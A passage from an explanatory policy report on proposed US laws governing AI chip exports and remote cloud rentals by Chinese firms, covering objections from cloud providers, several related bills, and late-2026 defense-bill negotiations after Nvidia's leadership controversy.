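In arguing for the bill, McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely on American chips. Since the November rule, that argument no longer applies to large rentals abroad, but it still holds for chips that never leave the United States. The bill would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for the November rule if a provider challenged it in court.

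### Objections to the bill

Cloud companies would bear most of the burden. Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, expects significant disruption because these companies built their compliance systems on the nearly twenty-year-old understanding that supplying computing power is not an export. They would have to screen customers and document transactions that export law has not covered so far. Latham & Watkins warn that customers might lose access while BIS considered a license application, and advise companies to provide for that in their contracts. A hospital or manufacturer that runs its daily business in the cloud could suffer more from a few weeks' interruption than from a license refusal it had time to plan for.

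A second objection is that Congress would leave too much to BIS. Latham & Watkins notes that the authority could cover much more technology than AI chips. Supporters can reply that the secretary must first find a serious risk, and that BIS already has equally broad power over physical exports but doesn't require a license for every laptop. The reply is reasonable, but BIS could skip asking for comments in advance, as it did in November, so cloud companies might not learn the details until a rule took effect.

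Neither objection applies with much force to the Cloud Security Act, which would impose no duties on providers. It would also stop no rental.

### Whether it would supply the missing regulations

The exceptions in the June amendment depend on export law, which currently rarely requires or authorizes a report about chips in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could change that, as the Virginia rental shows. The table assumes that BIS uses its new power to require a license for large rentals by Chinese-owned companies, and that the provider has discovered that the customer concealed a parent company in Shenzhen.

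| Law in force | Does the customer's rental need a license? | Could the provider report the customer to BIS without its consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | No | Probably not |
| Cloud Security Act only | No | Probably not, because no export rule applies |
| Remote Access Security Act only | Yes | Only by stretching an existing exception |
| Both | Yes | Probably yes, for customer records |

If both laws were in force, the unlicensed rental would itself be a violation, so the provider could report it without waiting for a special reporting rule. The provider could treat BIS's standing invitation to report violations as authorization to send billing records, but not the customer's training data or model.

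If Congress passed only the Remote Access Security Act, a cloud provider would need a license but would still be subject to the Stored Communications Act, which the bill does not amend. A customer that had concealed its parent company would be unlikely to consent to a report.

The Remote Access Security Act would therefore give BIS the legal power to issue the missing regulations, but BIS would still have to write them. Commerce has a mixed record on cloud rules. It took three years to propose the identity checks that Trump ordered in 2021, and it has apparently never finished them. Of the two bills, the Remote Access Security Act would accomplish more on its own, since BIS could use it to forbid a rental.

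### Moolenaar's other chip bills

Moolenaar has backed at least three other bills on AI chips since 2025, all of which control the hardware rather than its use over a network.

The GAIN AI Act (H.R. 5885) would require companies that want to sell advanced chips to countries of concern to certify that American buyers have priority, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill aims to protect America’s leadership in AI chips*. BIS adopted a milder version of this requirement in its January 2026 chip rule.

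The SCALE Act would tie chip exports to what China can make for itself. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), American companies could sell chips with up to 110% of the performance of chips an adversary already produces in quantity, which can mean enough to meet a quarter of that country's annual demand.

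The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) would require exported chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 lets Commerce choose among methods such as electronic location checks and periodic audits. The blogger Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when an audit is coming can move incriminating equipment first, and that a one-year deadline for the requirement is too long.

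Location checks would help against smuggling but would do little to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The chips that ByteDance rents in Johor could pass every check because they are where Oracle said they would be.

### The defense bill before the Nvidia affair

The campaign to put chip controls into the defense bill began well before the scandal at Nvidia. On 17 June, the day Gottheimer drafted his amendment, policy researchers and advocates asked congressional leaders to include five measures. Their letter, FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), has signatories from the conservative Heritage Foundation and Hudson Institute and from AI safety advocacy groups. They wanted the Remote Access Security Act and identity checks by cloud providers. They did not ask for an exception to the privacy law, though providers would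 probably need one to share the results freely.

By July, lawmakers were moving to add three China-related measures to the defense bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Republicans agreed to put chip bills into a manager's amendment, a large package of changes that committee leaders assemble. But the Senate did not take up the defense bill before the elections. According to The Record, Democrats had blocked it in a dispute over Trump's policy on Iran. In mid-October, only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

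The industry used the delay to lobby. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a 3 September letter from groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. The groups argued that location tracking would convince foreign buyers that they could not trust American technology. Anthropic was the notable exception to this lobbying among the leading AI companies. The Dutch government objected to a separate bill on chipmaking machines because it would restrict ASML, the Dutch company that makes many of them.

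### Huang's resignation, return and testimony

Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive in November, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang of Megaspeed, strengthened the campaign. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. The next day Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that many Republicans were signaling support for tighter controls, and predicted, without a count of votes, that there might be enough to override a veto. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, told Politico that the Banking Committee would pursue the matter even if Trump pressed Republicans to drop it. He referred to Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, as its chairman, a post she could take in January. Cotton said Megaspeed was "just the tip of the iceberg" and named smuggling and remote access as ways for China to obtain advanced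 chips.

In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to leave chip controls out of the defense bill, arguing that they would harm the American chip industry. Opponents of such controls had succeeded a year earlier, when Nvidia, with White House backing, persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act from the 2025 defense bill.

Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Scott's approval was the last that House and Senate leaders needed. Also on 3 December, Jensen Huang testified before Scott's committee and acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana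 Republican, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to fight his bill and now claiming to support it.

Nvidia had already announced on 30 November that companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out its chips would have to use software that can track the processors for US government audits. This weakens the industry's argument that tracking by itself would drive foreign customers away.

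### What the final defense bill may contain

According to Faisal, the agreement covers Banks's AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. For B200 sales to China, the ban would temporarily replace BIS's presumption of denial, and BIS could not waive it. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar controls. Negotiators softened it so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

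The AI Overwatch Act also contains language, backed by McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. If the final text covers only those data centers, it would largely write the November rule's policy into law and leave out rentals of chips in US data centers. If it follows the House's definition of remote access, BIS could regulate both overseas and domestic rentals. This is the most important open question in the negotiations for the Cloud Security Act, because it determines whether providers will have export rules on domestic rentals to report under.

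Banks pressed the Senate to act in remarks that his office released on 6 December. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that he described measures from McCormick, Cotton and Senator Pete Ricketts as "baked into" the legislation. He also said that over 60% of Americans opposed sending the best chips to China. In the survey he cited, the figure was slightly lower, with 57% favoring strict limits on such sales and 36% opposing them. IANS's account of the survey mentions sales but not rentals.

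Leaders had expected to release the text of the package in the first week of December. Both chambers must still pass it, and Trump must sign it or Congress must override his veto. Neither Faisal nor Banks lists the Cloud Security Act among its measures. Negotiators could still add the Act, but they would presumably want the consent of the Judiciary Committees, as they wanted Scott's for the chip bills. There is no sign that anyone has asked the committees.
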